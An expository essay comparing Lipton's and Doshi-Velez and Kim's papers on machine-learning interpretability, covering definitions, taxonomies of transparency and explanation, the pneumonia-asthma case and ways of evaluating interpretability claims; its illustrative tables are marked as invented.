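# Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" and Doshi-Velez and Kim's "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" compared

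## The two papers and what they agree on

Researchers call a machine learning model interpretable when people can in some sense understand it or the reasons for its output, but they disagree about which sense. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the previous five years, but little consensus on what interpretability means or how to evaluate it. Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that the term stands for several distinct ideas, and that the field will make no progress until someone separates them.

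Lipton limits his argument to supervised learning, the method behind most automated decisions at the time. A training algorithm takes a large collection of inputs paired with known answers, such as CT scans and diagnoses, and produces a model that predicts the answer for a new input. A fixed rule can then turn the prediction into an action. For example, a spam filter may discard any message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds a threshold. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy on examples they held back from training, but this score can make a model look better than it is. If the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs, a model may label every orange object a basketball and still do well on the held-back photographs.

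People call a model a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot reason about how it gets from one to the other. Neural networks have this reputation, but simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs, usually do not.

### Authors and versions

Lipton first questioned that contrast in April 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post for the data-science site KDnuggets. He ended the post by asking why we want interpretability, which notion of it applies, and what we are willing to give up for it. He developed the ideas into a paper for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), changing "Myth" to "Mythos" in the title, and posted a revision on the preprint server arXiv in March 2017. The magazine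 *ACM Queue* published the article in its May–June 2018 issue, by which time Lipton was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Finale Doshi-Velez, of Harvard University, and Been Kim, then at Google Brain, contributed equally to the other paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It went online on 28 February 2017 as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017). It had its current title by 8 March, when Peng (2017) recommended it to readers of a statistics blog in *When do we need interpretability?* The definition, the scenarios and the proposed tests are the same in both versions.

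Doshi-Velez and Kim returned to the material in their paper twice. They presented it with new examples in a tutorial at ICML in 2017, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017). A year later, their chapter "Considerations for Evaluation and Generalization in Interpretable Machine Learning" appeared at the front of a Springer collection, *Explainable and Interpretable Models in Computer Vision and Machine Learning* (Escalante, Escalera and colleagues, 2018). The chapter covers much of the same material: a definition, when interpretability matters, a taxonomy of tests and advice to researchers.

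### The shared complaint

Lipton complains that researchers keep proposing "interpretable" algorithms without defining the term. He argues that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has bothered to write down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about which models are interpretable "exhibit a quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggests that the term is ill-defined, because researchers differ both in what they want from interpretability and in how they propose to achieve it. The preprint said only that such claims "may exhibit" a quasi-scientific character. Between the preprint and the published version, Lipton wrote *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a short paper for a symposium on interpretable machine learning. In it he complained that technical solutions had arrived before the technical questions, and that sometimes the only evidence offered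 that a model is interpretable is an appealing picture it produces.

Doshi-Velez and Kim reached a similar conclusion by looking at how researchers support claims of interpretability. Some show that a system is useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and infer that it must be interpretable. Others declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with only a few inputs, and then look for the best model within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that both approaches rest largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

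Doshi-Velez and Kim are gentler than Lipton about the field's lack of rigour. They answer "yes and no" to whether it should worry anyone. People are the right judges of what people can understand, and the usual candidates for interpretability do look reasonable to them. But a first impression gives researchers no way to rank a model that relies on a few features against one that relies on a few prototypes (typical examples), or to tell whether a method that helped in one application will help in another. Doshi-Velez and Kim include their own work in this criticism. One or both of them co-wrote three of the five papers they list as examples of the argument from usefulness, and on a slide in the tutorial they admit to having made such claims too.

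Lipton objects mainly that researchers don't define what they mean by interpretability, while Doshi-Velez and Kim object mainly that researchers don't give evidence that their methods achieve it. In practice the two problems occur together, because nobody can test a claim that hasn't been clearly defined.

### Mismatch and incompleteness

Both papers argue that people want interpretable models, even when those models already predict well, because the formal statement of the problem has left something out.

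Lipton argues that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, predictive performance on a test set, does not match what matters when the model is used in the real world. He reasons that the common metrics require only predictions and true answers, so if people who have those scores still ask for an interpretation, they must care about something the scores do not measure. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, but it is hard to see how anyone would write a function that measures ethics.

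He then sorts the purposes he found in the literature under five headings.

- **Trust.** This could mean confidence that the model performs well, or simply feeling at ease with it. It could also mean readiness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong: if it errs only where people err too, handing over costs nothing.
- **Causality.** Researchers hope that the associations in a model will suggest causes which they can go on to test, as with smoking and lung cancer, although an unobserved factor may lie behind both variables.
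- **Transferability.** People want the model to keep working when conditions differ from those in its training data, or when somebody is trying to fool it.
- **Informativeness.** The model may be there to help a person decide, for instance by pointing a doctor to similar cases.
- **Fair and ethical decision-making.** Courts already use predictions of reoffending, and an accuracy score offers little assurance that those predictions do not discriminate by race.

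Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from an "incompleteness" in how the problem is formalized, which hinders both optimizing and evaluating a system. They also give five cases to illustrate this, rather than to survey what other authors had said.

- **Scientific understanding.** Nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so a scientist asks for explanations and tries to turn them into knowledge.
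- **Safety.** Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system, such as a semi-autonomous car, might fail.
- **Ethics.** A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and designers may overlook a bias altogether. Nobody set out to put gender bias into word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words); it came in with the data.
- **Mismatched objectives.** The algorithm optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might aim at cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment.
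- **Multi-objective trade-offs.** Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one buys how much of the other.

Mismatch, the idea that ties Lipton's whole list together, is only one of five kinds of incompleteness in Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Lipton uses the word more broadly. Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve it for a wrong or partial objective. Lipton also applies it to training data that do not resemble the conditions of use, to an online shop whose products and customers change, and to a model that alters the environment it was meant to predict. He would count much of what they file under safety or ethics as mismatch. Incompleteness is still a slightly broader idea. Trade-offs fit Lipton's account least well, because each goal may be fully specified and someone still has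 to decide, perhaps case by case, how to balance them.

The second list omits trust and causality because Doshi-Velez and Kim count them, along with fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness and usability, among the properties that interpretability can help people check. Where a research community has formally defined such a property, as in parts of the work on privacy and fairness, it can make rigorous progress without interpretability. Lipton also thinks people turn to interpretability when they lack a formal criterion. If designers could write their real objectives as simple mathematical functions, he argues, they might just add them to the training objective and consider the problem solved.

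Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which Lipton does not do. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several measurements may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. Similarly, when a model is trained on a small data set or with limited sensors, the unknowns produce variance that a statistician can quantify. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. Their example is the effect of using domain knowledge to choose a model.

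The distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness matters because they have different remedies. Someone facing uncertainty can gather more data or report wider error bars without needing an explanation from the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez say in their tutorial that neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm will help with incompleteness. They rename incompleteness "underspecification" there, which is easy to confuse with Lipton's description of the task of interpretation itself as "underspecified". Lipton is criticizing researchers who have not settled what an interpretation should provide.

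### The pneumonia model

Both bodies of work include a medical case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In a 1990s project on cost-effective health care, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The training produced a rule that patients who also had asthma were at lower risk.

Doctors believe the opposite, and their belief probably produced the pattern. They regarded pneumonia patients with asthma as being in danger, so they admitted them at once and treated them aggressively. The treatment worked well enough that fewer of these patients died, and the training algorithm learned the association between asthma and survival from the hospital records. The rule described those records correctly. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needs care most urgently, patients with asthma might get less of the aggressive treatment that had kept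 their death rate low.

Lipton treats the case as a problem of transferability, because using the model changes the conditions under which it was accurate, and it then fails. By 2018 he was also more cautious about the explanation, qualifying the role of treatment with "presumably". Kim and Doshi-Velez treat the case as a question of safety. They used it in the tutorial but not in the *Roadmap* a few months earlier. Both descriptions fit, because the model was trained to predict deaths under existing care, whereas the hospital wants to know who would be in danger without that care (mismatch), and nobody had written the effect of treatment into the problem (incompleteness).

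The case also shows how this problem differs from uncertainty. A hundred times as many records from the same hospitals would have measured the link between asthma and survival more exactly, but the rule would have been just as dangerous in triage. A held-back test set from those hospitals would not have exposed the danger either. A reader who knows enough medicine to find the rule odd, such as a doctor, could expose it. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that interpretability can help to expose safety problems, not that it amounts to safety.

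### When interpretability is unnecessary

Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanation is unnecessary if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second condition, because errors there can have severe consequences, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

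The tutorial adds another reason to do without interpretability, which is that people who understand a system may game it. Lipton had already given an example from credit scoring. FICO cites interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, and borrowers can raise their scores by requesting larger credit lines while spending no more than before. He uses the example to show that people can undermine a model's predictions, but does not say that lenders should keep their models opaque.

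Lipton's analysis of trust includes a case where interpretability is unnecessary, though he gives no list of such cases. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He also warns against giving up predictive power for transparency (an understanding of how the model works) merely to satisfy institutional prejudice against new methods. Building doctors' trust with simple models in the short term might get in the way of better health care later. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* he considers demands that interpretability could never meet. If people insist that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no method of interpretation can make a supervised model acceptable. Doshi-Velez and Kim's two conditions cover cases where explanation is unnecessary,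 but not cases like this one, where no explanation would be enough.

### Who cites whom

The *Roadmap* and Lipton's 2018 article share six references, including two papers from 2015, one led by Kim and the other by Doshi-Velez. The *Roadmap* does not list Lipton's workshop paper, which had been in circulation for some months, and the tutorial slides do not mention him. The 2018 Springer chapter lists the 2016 version of his paper, as well as the 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues that supplied the pneumonia case.

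Lipton, in turn, cites only earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. His March 2017 revision and the 2018 article each cite Kim's doctoral thesis, two other papers led by Kim and one led by Doshi-Velez. He cites the thesis, among other works, for the view that trust requires interpretability, which he goes on to question. Neither text cites "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", which had been online for a few weeks at most when the revision came out and for more than a year when the 2018 article did. His *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, from November 2017, has only five references, none to work by Kim or Doshi-Velez.

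## Whether interpretability is several things or one

Lipton's case for treating "interpretability" as several distinct ideas runs as follows:

1. Researchers want interpretability for different ends, such as trust or the discovery of causes.
2. They apply the word to different properties of models and to different techniques.
3. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.
4. So anyone who calls a model interpretable has to say which property they mean.

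The argument depends most on the claim that a model can have some of these properties without the others. Mercury and electrical thermometers respond to different physical effects, but their readings agree, so forecasters don't need to specify which kind of temperature they mean. If the properties of an interpretable model always occurred together, researchers could measure any one of them, and the vagueness of the word "interpretable" would do little harm.

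### Lipton's taxonomy

Lipton sorts the properties and techniques into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it has three forms.

- **Simulatability** is transparency of the whole model. A person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** is transparency of the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
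- **Algorithmic transparency** is transparency of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

Simulatability can itself mean either that a person can take in the whole model or that they can work through a single prediction. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them, so a person could easily check a prediction without being able to take in the whole tree. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. No type of model is always simulatable, since even a list of rules can be too long for anyone to work through.

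Lipton also warns against trusting decomposability too much. A linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without them, vaccination may only be a sign that the patient is vulnerable. A reader would be wrong to take the weight as a measure of the vaccine's effect.

The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, which can draw useful information from a trained model without showing how it works. Lipton describes four kinds.

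- **Text.** A second model puts the first one's behaviour into words. In one system, a model learned to play a game while another learned from human players' commentary to explain its strategy.
- **Visualization.** Researchers make pictures of what a model has learned. When they altered images to excite certain parts of an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the training set contained so many animals.
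- **Local explanation.** This covers a single prediction. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that would most change the output if they changed, but moving one pixel may produce a very different map.
- **Example.** The system reports which other cases the model treats as most similar, much as a doctor cites case studies to support a treatment.

In the preprint, Lipton says the division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to find out what individual parameters do.

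### Linear models, networks and people

A linear model with thousands of engineered features (inputs that analysts compute from the raw data), a compact neural network and a human decision-maker each have some of the properties but lack others.

| | Large linear model | Compact neural network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No | Yes, if small enough | No |
| Decomposability | No | In part | No |
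| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | No | No |
| Post-hoc explanation | Possible | Possible | Yes |

A prediction from a linear model with 5,000 inputs takes 5,000 multiplications, and if the inputs are heavily engineered, their weights mean little. Only the model's training procedure is then transparent. A neural network with four inputs, three intermediate units and one output needs just 15 multiplications and a few simple functions, which a patient person could work through on paper. But nobody can guarantee that the training methods for neural networks will succeed on a new problem. A manager who rejects a job applicant can give reasons, although no one can step through the calculation in the manager's brain, and the process that produced the decision may be separate from the one that produced the reasons.

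Many people believe that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks (those with many layers) are not. This is true of algorithmic transparency, but otherwise depends on the model. Lipton argues that developers must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because linear models need heavily engineered features to compete with deep networks, which work on raw or lightly processed data. In a 2016 study of clinical records, he and two colleagues found that linear models could approach the performance of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Deep networks also learn rich internal representations, which suit some kinds of post-hoc explanation. Lipton grants that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, but sees no theoretical reason why this must be so.

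Lipton's case for the decomposability of deep networks is incomplete. He defines decomposability as a property of every input, parameter and calculation, but in this comparison he relies on the inputs alone. A blood-pressure reading has a plain meaning, but one of a network's million weights usually has none. By his definition, neither the deep network nor the heavily engineered linear model is decomposable. The properties are still distinct, because the large linear model, the compact network and the manager each have a different combination of them.

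In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He answers that it is if "interpretable" means simple, and that it may be if the word means able to give verbal explanations, since a post-hoc technique could supply them. But it isn't interpretable if the word means able to explain which dynamics in the world the decision depends on. He writes that the answers for a human decision-maker are "nearly opposite".

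The different senses of interpretability might still have something in common. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call interpretability a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs together a variety of meanings. They warn that papers that seem to respond to each other may be about different concepts. They also criticize an equation that treats "intelligence", another suitcase word, as a single quantity. But they allow that a suitcase word may reflect an overarching concept, and that it can usefully name a broad aim, as "artificial intelligence" might name a university department.

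### One definition, with details to come from data

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a candidate for that overarching concept. They start from the Merriam-Webster definition of "interpret", which is to explain or to present in understandable terms, and define interpretability in machine learning as the ability to do this "to a human". But they write that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Scholars have variously treated explanations as logical proofs and as accounts of a mechanism, and psychologists have only begun to study what makes some explanations better than others.

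Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition covers most of Lipton's list. A short set of rules presents a model in understandable terms, and a saliency map may explain a single prediction. Algorithmic transparency fits less well, because a proof about training does not explain to a user why the model gave a particular answer. The definition also does not specify who has to understand, or how well, so it cannot be used to rank methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim want to use data to derive operational definitions, which specify how to measure what they define.

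Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a matrix in which each row is a real-world task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well the method performed on the task. One entry might show how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Researchers would then factorize the matrix by looking for a few numbers to describe each task and each method that can be combined to reproduce the entries. Recommendation systems use a similar technique to predict which films a viewer will like. Here it might predict which methods suit a new task, and the dimensions it uncovered would represent the factors that matter to interpretability.

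A small example with invented numbers shows what such a matrix could reveal. Suppose experimenters measured how many percentage points each method added to the share of correct decisions.

| Task | Short decision tree | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a lender for discrimination | 13 | 7 |
| Choosing a treatment at the bedside | 6 | 10 |

Suppose each method had a single interpretability score, and a higher score always meant better results. The tree would then have to score higher than the similar cases because it works better for the audit, and lower because it works worse for the bedside decision, which is impossible.

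Two dimensions can reproduce the table: how well a method shows overall patterns, and how quickly it clarifies a single case. Suppose the tree scores 3 and 1 on these dimensions, and the similar cases score 1 and 3. Suppose also that the dimensions have weights of 4 and 1 in the audit, and 1 and 3 at the bedside. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the tree 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13 in the audit and 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 at the bedside. The similar cases get 7 and 10.

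This fit proves nothing about the two dimensions, because two dimensions can reproduce any table with two rows. Dimensions are informative only if a few of them can reproduce a table with many tasks and many methods. Even then, researchers have to work out what each dimension means. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect them to alternate between guessing why certain tasks or methods share a dimension and checking the guess.

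A plan that starts from one definition could confirm Lipton's view that interpretability is several things, since no single scale would describe how useful methods are if their ranking kept changing from task to task. One scale might be enough if the ranking stayed the same across all tasks, even if authors kept using "interpretability" in different senses.

### The factors Doshi-Velez and Kim expect

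Doshi-Velez and Kim expect interpretability to have several dimensions. They suggest that tasks differ in whether the user needs to know general patterns or the reasons for one decision, in how much time the user has, and in what the user already knows. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting inappropriate language on social media may call for similar explanations, because both involve a fairly quick decision about a single case. Tasks may also differ in which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly. Someone curious about how self-driving cars make decisions needs a different explanation from an engineer with a list of sensor inputs that might send the car off the road.

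The proposed factors for methods concern "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw feature such as a pixel, a derived one such as "chair", or a prototype. Methods differ in the form and number of their chunks, whether they build larger chunks out of smaller ones, how the chunks combine, and how they convey uncertainty. The number of chunks does not determine which explanation is simpler, because one prototype can contain far more information than one feature. Expertise also matters, since a clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, and experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

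*Explanation from Specification* (2020) gives these factors a more central role. It proposes eliciting them as a separate task and using them to guide algorithm design. Filling in the matrix would take a lot of work, since every entry needs a test in a real application.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, produced something like a small matrix with simpler questions. 400 French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit. One group of 100 got no explanation, and another saw a points system based on a logistic regression. The other two groups saw explanations of a small neural network. One got Shapley values, which show how much each input contributed to the refusal, and the other got counterfactuals, which show what change in the loan's amount or duration would have led to approval. Participants then answered two questions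 of each type, and the average numbers of correct answers were as follows.

| Question | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this input help or hurt? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change the application? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What if your circumstances were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values did better than counterfactuals on questions about whether an input had helped, and much worse on questions about how to change the application, although both explained the same network. This is not very surprising, because the counterfactuals dealt with the two inputs that participants had to change. Still, it shows that information that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another. The points system was well ahead of both on the other two types of question, so the table gives less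 support to the idea that every method is best for some purpose. The table also covers only three types of question about one imaginary loan, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim want a range of real tasks.

### Whether experiments can settle the question

Lipton's March 2017 revision objects to relying on experiments, arguing that if the formulation of a problem is flawed, neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient to address the underlying problem. The 2018 article omits this line. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton adds that deciding which definitions of interpretability are important is a "normative question", and he wants researchers to ask doctors and other stakeholders what they want. On this view, researchers could fill a matrix with accurate measurements without measuring the kinds of interpretability that matter.

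Doshi-Velez and Kim do not address this objection, but their plan suggests an answer. Whoever builds the matrix must choose the tasks and decide what counts as doing them well, and these choices express a judgement about what interpretability is for. For example, they suggest a collection of loan cases in which a system helps a lawyer deal with discrimination. Including it makes discrimination one of the things that count, and anyone who thinks the selection leaves something out can propose another row.

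That answers only part of the objection, because the experiments cannot justify the selection of tasks. Lipton notes, for instance, that little published work on interpretability addresses contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. If no row of the matrix tested whether rejected applicants could use an explanation to challenge the decision, the matrix would not show that a method was excellent for this, however carefully researchers ran the other experiments. The matrix would make the normative judgement visible, but people would still have to argue for it on other grounds.

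### Dropping the word or formalizing it

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that a unifying concept would be of much use. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can assess whether a particular technical feature formally defines it. In many cases people want interpretability only as a means to an end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other means. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem confuses the problem with one possible solution. Krishnan recommends discussing the ends directly where possible.

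This supports Lipton's complaint about the word "interpretability" and goes further than his remedy, which is to keep using the word but specify the sense. It also counts against Doshi-Velez and Kim's hope of deriving a definition from data. It is a weaker objection to their matrix, because the rows are tasks people want to accomplish. Researchers could add a column for a statistical test for discrimination that offers no explanation, and see whether it helped the lawyer more than any explanation did.

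Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, take the opposite course and propose a single formal definition. They represent the model by a function *m*, the user's own reasoning by a function *h*, and the translation of the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms by *τ*. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

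In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model has two inputs, which the user reads as "one" and "red", and an output read as "even". For an object that is neither a one nor red, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user can also translate the inputs first and then work out that the object is even. The model is fully interpretable to that user if the two routes give the same answer for every input, and partially interpretable if they agree only for some. Checking every input is infeasible even for tiny images, since a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) forms. Barbiero and colleagues therefore check agreement on a much smaller set of concepts that preserve the information relevant to the task.

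The 2025 definition supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's position, because it is a single definition and depends on a human user. Barbiero and colleagues say it encompasses existing informal notions, though they also call it "not universal". The definition captures little of what Lipton calls transparency. A doctor who happened to agree with a neural network on every diagnosis would satisfy the equation without knowing anything about how the network works.

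The same group has since conceded that a user's ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add three conditions. The model must keep only the information the task needs, its variables must mean the same as the user's, and it must have a form the user can reason about, such as a linear form for a user who reasons only in linear terms. They hypothesize that the four conditions together are enough. They also criticize Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim for offering neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models.

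Barbiero and colleagues come closer to Lipton by moving from one condition to four, since a model can meet some of the conditions and fail others. But they still defend a single concept, because they require all four, whereas Lipton would call a model interpretable in one sense and not in another. Their concept also excludes much of what researchers call interpretability. For example, traditional feature-attribution methods, a large family of post-hoc explanations that includes Shapley values, fail the condition on information. The formal definition is a proposal for how to use the word in future, so it does not contradict Lipton's claim that researchers have been using it for several different things.

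## How a claim of interpretability should be tested

Researchers who claim that a model or explanation is interpretable, in any sense of the word, need evidence for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test should match the claim, as it should in the rest of machine learning. Someone who builds a game-playing program might show that it beats a human player, while someone who proposes a general method should show that it works on a variety of standard data sets. Likewise, a claim that a method helps doctors needs a different test from a claim that it finds shorter lists of rules.

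### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests by who takes part and what they do.

| Evaluation | Participants | Task | Cost | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts or other intended users | The real task, or a shorter or partial version | High | Claims about a particular application |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate | Claims about explanations in general, such as which kinds people grasp in a hurry |
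| Functionally grounded | None | Calculating a formal proxy, such as the number of rules | Low | Improving on models or proxies that people have already validated |

In an application-grounded test, experimenters measure whether people do the job better, for example by catching more errors, discovering new facts or discriminating less. Doshi-Velez and Kim want experimenters to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people for the same purpose. They consider success strong evidence because the test measures performance on the task the system is meant for. But experts' time is expensive. In a study described on AIhub, a website about AI research, fraud analysts had to take time from their daily work to participate. The researchers tried LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, three popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. None improved the analysts'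 decisions over the baseline.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper and can draw on far more people. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs, which we can illustrate with a simple loan model that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income.

- **Binary forced choice.** Participants see two explanations of a refusal and pick the one they think is better.
- **Forward simulation.** Participants see the explanation and an applicant with debts of 45%, and must predict that the model will refuse. The right answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong about the applicant.
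- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants also see the refusal, and must say what would turn it into an approval. Here the applicant would have to bring the debts down to 40%.

Researchers still use the two simulation tests. For example, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used both to compare how well people understand different types of explanation.

Functionally grounded tests need neither participants nor ethics board approval. Once researchers have chosen a proxy for interpretability, they can optimize for it, but choosing the proxy is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most appropriate after somebody has validated the proxy or the class of models, for instance in a human-grounded experiment. A researcher could then make decision trees more accurate and rely on earlier evidence that people understand them. They also allow these tests when a method is not yet mature, or when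 experiments on people would be unethical. In those cases a good score shows only that the method did well on the proxy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want the needs of real tasks to determine what goes into the simplified tasks, and scores on proxies to reflect performance in real settings.

### What Lipton counts as proof

Lipton sets different standards for transparency and post-hoc explanations, the two halves of his taxonomy. If a model has a form of transparency, he writes, "this can be shown directly". He says researchers who offer post-hoc explanations should set a clear objective and provide evidence that the explanations achieve it. He does not specify what kind of evidence, so any of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests might qualify if it suited the objective.

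Algorithmic transparency can be shown directly, for example with a convergence proof. Such a proof is valid whether or not users can follow it, so an experiment with participants would add nothing.

It fits simulatability less well, because simulatability requires that a person can work through the model in reasonable time. Researchers can count a model's operations without involving people, but they cannot learn from the count how many operations people can manage. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, investigated this with 1,000 participants. They asked people to run models on given inputs and to work out what the models would predict if the inputs changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. This result supports using the count as a proxy for simulatability, but researchers had to test people to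 establish it.

Decomposability has a similar problem, because a weight that is meaningful to one person may confuse another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model of apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The weight compensated for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model also used. A statistician might find this unremarkable, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that it confused their participants or looked like a mistake. Algorithmic transparency is therefore the only one of Lipton's three forms of transparency that can be shown without finding out what people understand.

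### Correctness and preference

In the March 2017 revision, Lipton already asked how an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing", and warned that people who optimize explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

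The 2018 article keeps the warning and adds three passages about correctness. In the first, Lipton notes that he has discussed only the form of verbal explanations, not what would make them correct. He complains that the literature has "dodged the issue", sometimes by taking a subjective view and "asking people what they prefer". In the second, he writes that visualizations also lack a rigorous standard of correctness. The third concerns LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. Users of LIME have to choose settings, such as how to divide an image into patches, and Lipton asks who is to say which settings are correct when nobody has rigorously defined the objective.

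Researchers now often call this kind of correctness faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing. They have many ways to measure it but still no neutral standard. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. They argue that every such method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They also report that researchers evaluating methods on the same benchmarks have reached different conclusions about which is most faithful.

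Lipton does not discuss Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests, but one can infer that his complaint applies fully to binary forced choice, in which people say what they prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't claim much for that test either, calling it a quantitative version of a basic check on whether explanations seem reasonable.

The complaint mostly doesn't apply to forward simulation, because the model's actual output determines the right answer. An attractive explanation that misdescribes the model should lead people to wrong predictions. The complaint also mostly doesn't apply to tests on real tasks, which are scored by whether the diagnosis was right or the fraud was real. But neither test guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model. People can predict a model's output while misunderstanding how the model produced it, and an explanation might improve a doctor's diagnosis by mentioning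 a symptom that the model ignored.

Preferences are still good evidence for some claims. If trust means feeling at ease with a model, the obvious way to test for it is to ask people. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, recruited 128 people to study perceived understanding and perceived trust. Such measures suit claims about perceptions, but not about how much people actually understood.

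### An example with three different results

Suppose a hospital has two models that sort pneumonia patients into high and low risk, and both have wrongly learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The first is a list of five rules. It is short because one input is a medical-history score that combines a dozen conditions, and asthma improves that score. The second has 20 rules, five for each of four age groups, and one rule in each group explicitly treats asthma as lowering the risk. Researchers evaluate both models in three ways, with these invented results.

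| Test | Short list | Larger model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 5 | 20 | Short list |
| Lay people's correct predictions of the output | 82% | 82% | Neither |
| Doctors who notice the asthma error | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 | Larger model |

The short list does better on rule count. The two models do equally well on forward simulation, because participants apply five rules to each patient with either one. The larger model does better with doctors because they can read its rule about asthma, whereas with the short list they would have to ask how the score was calculated.

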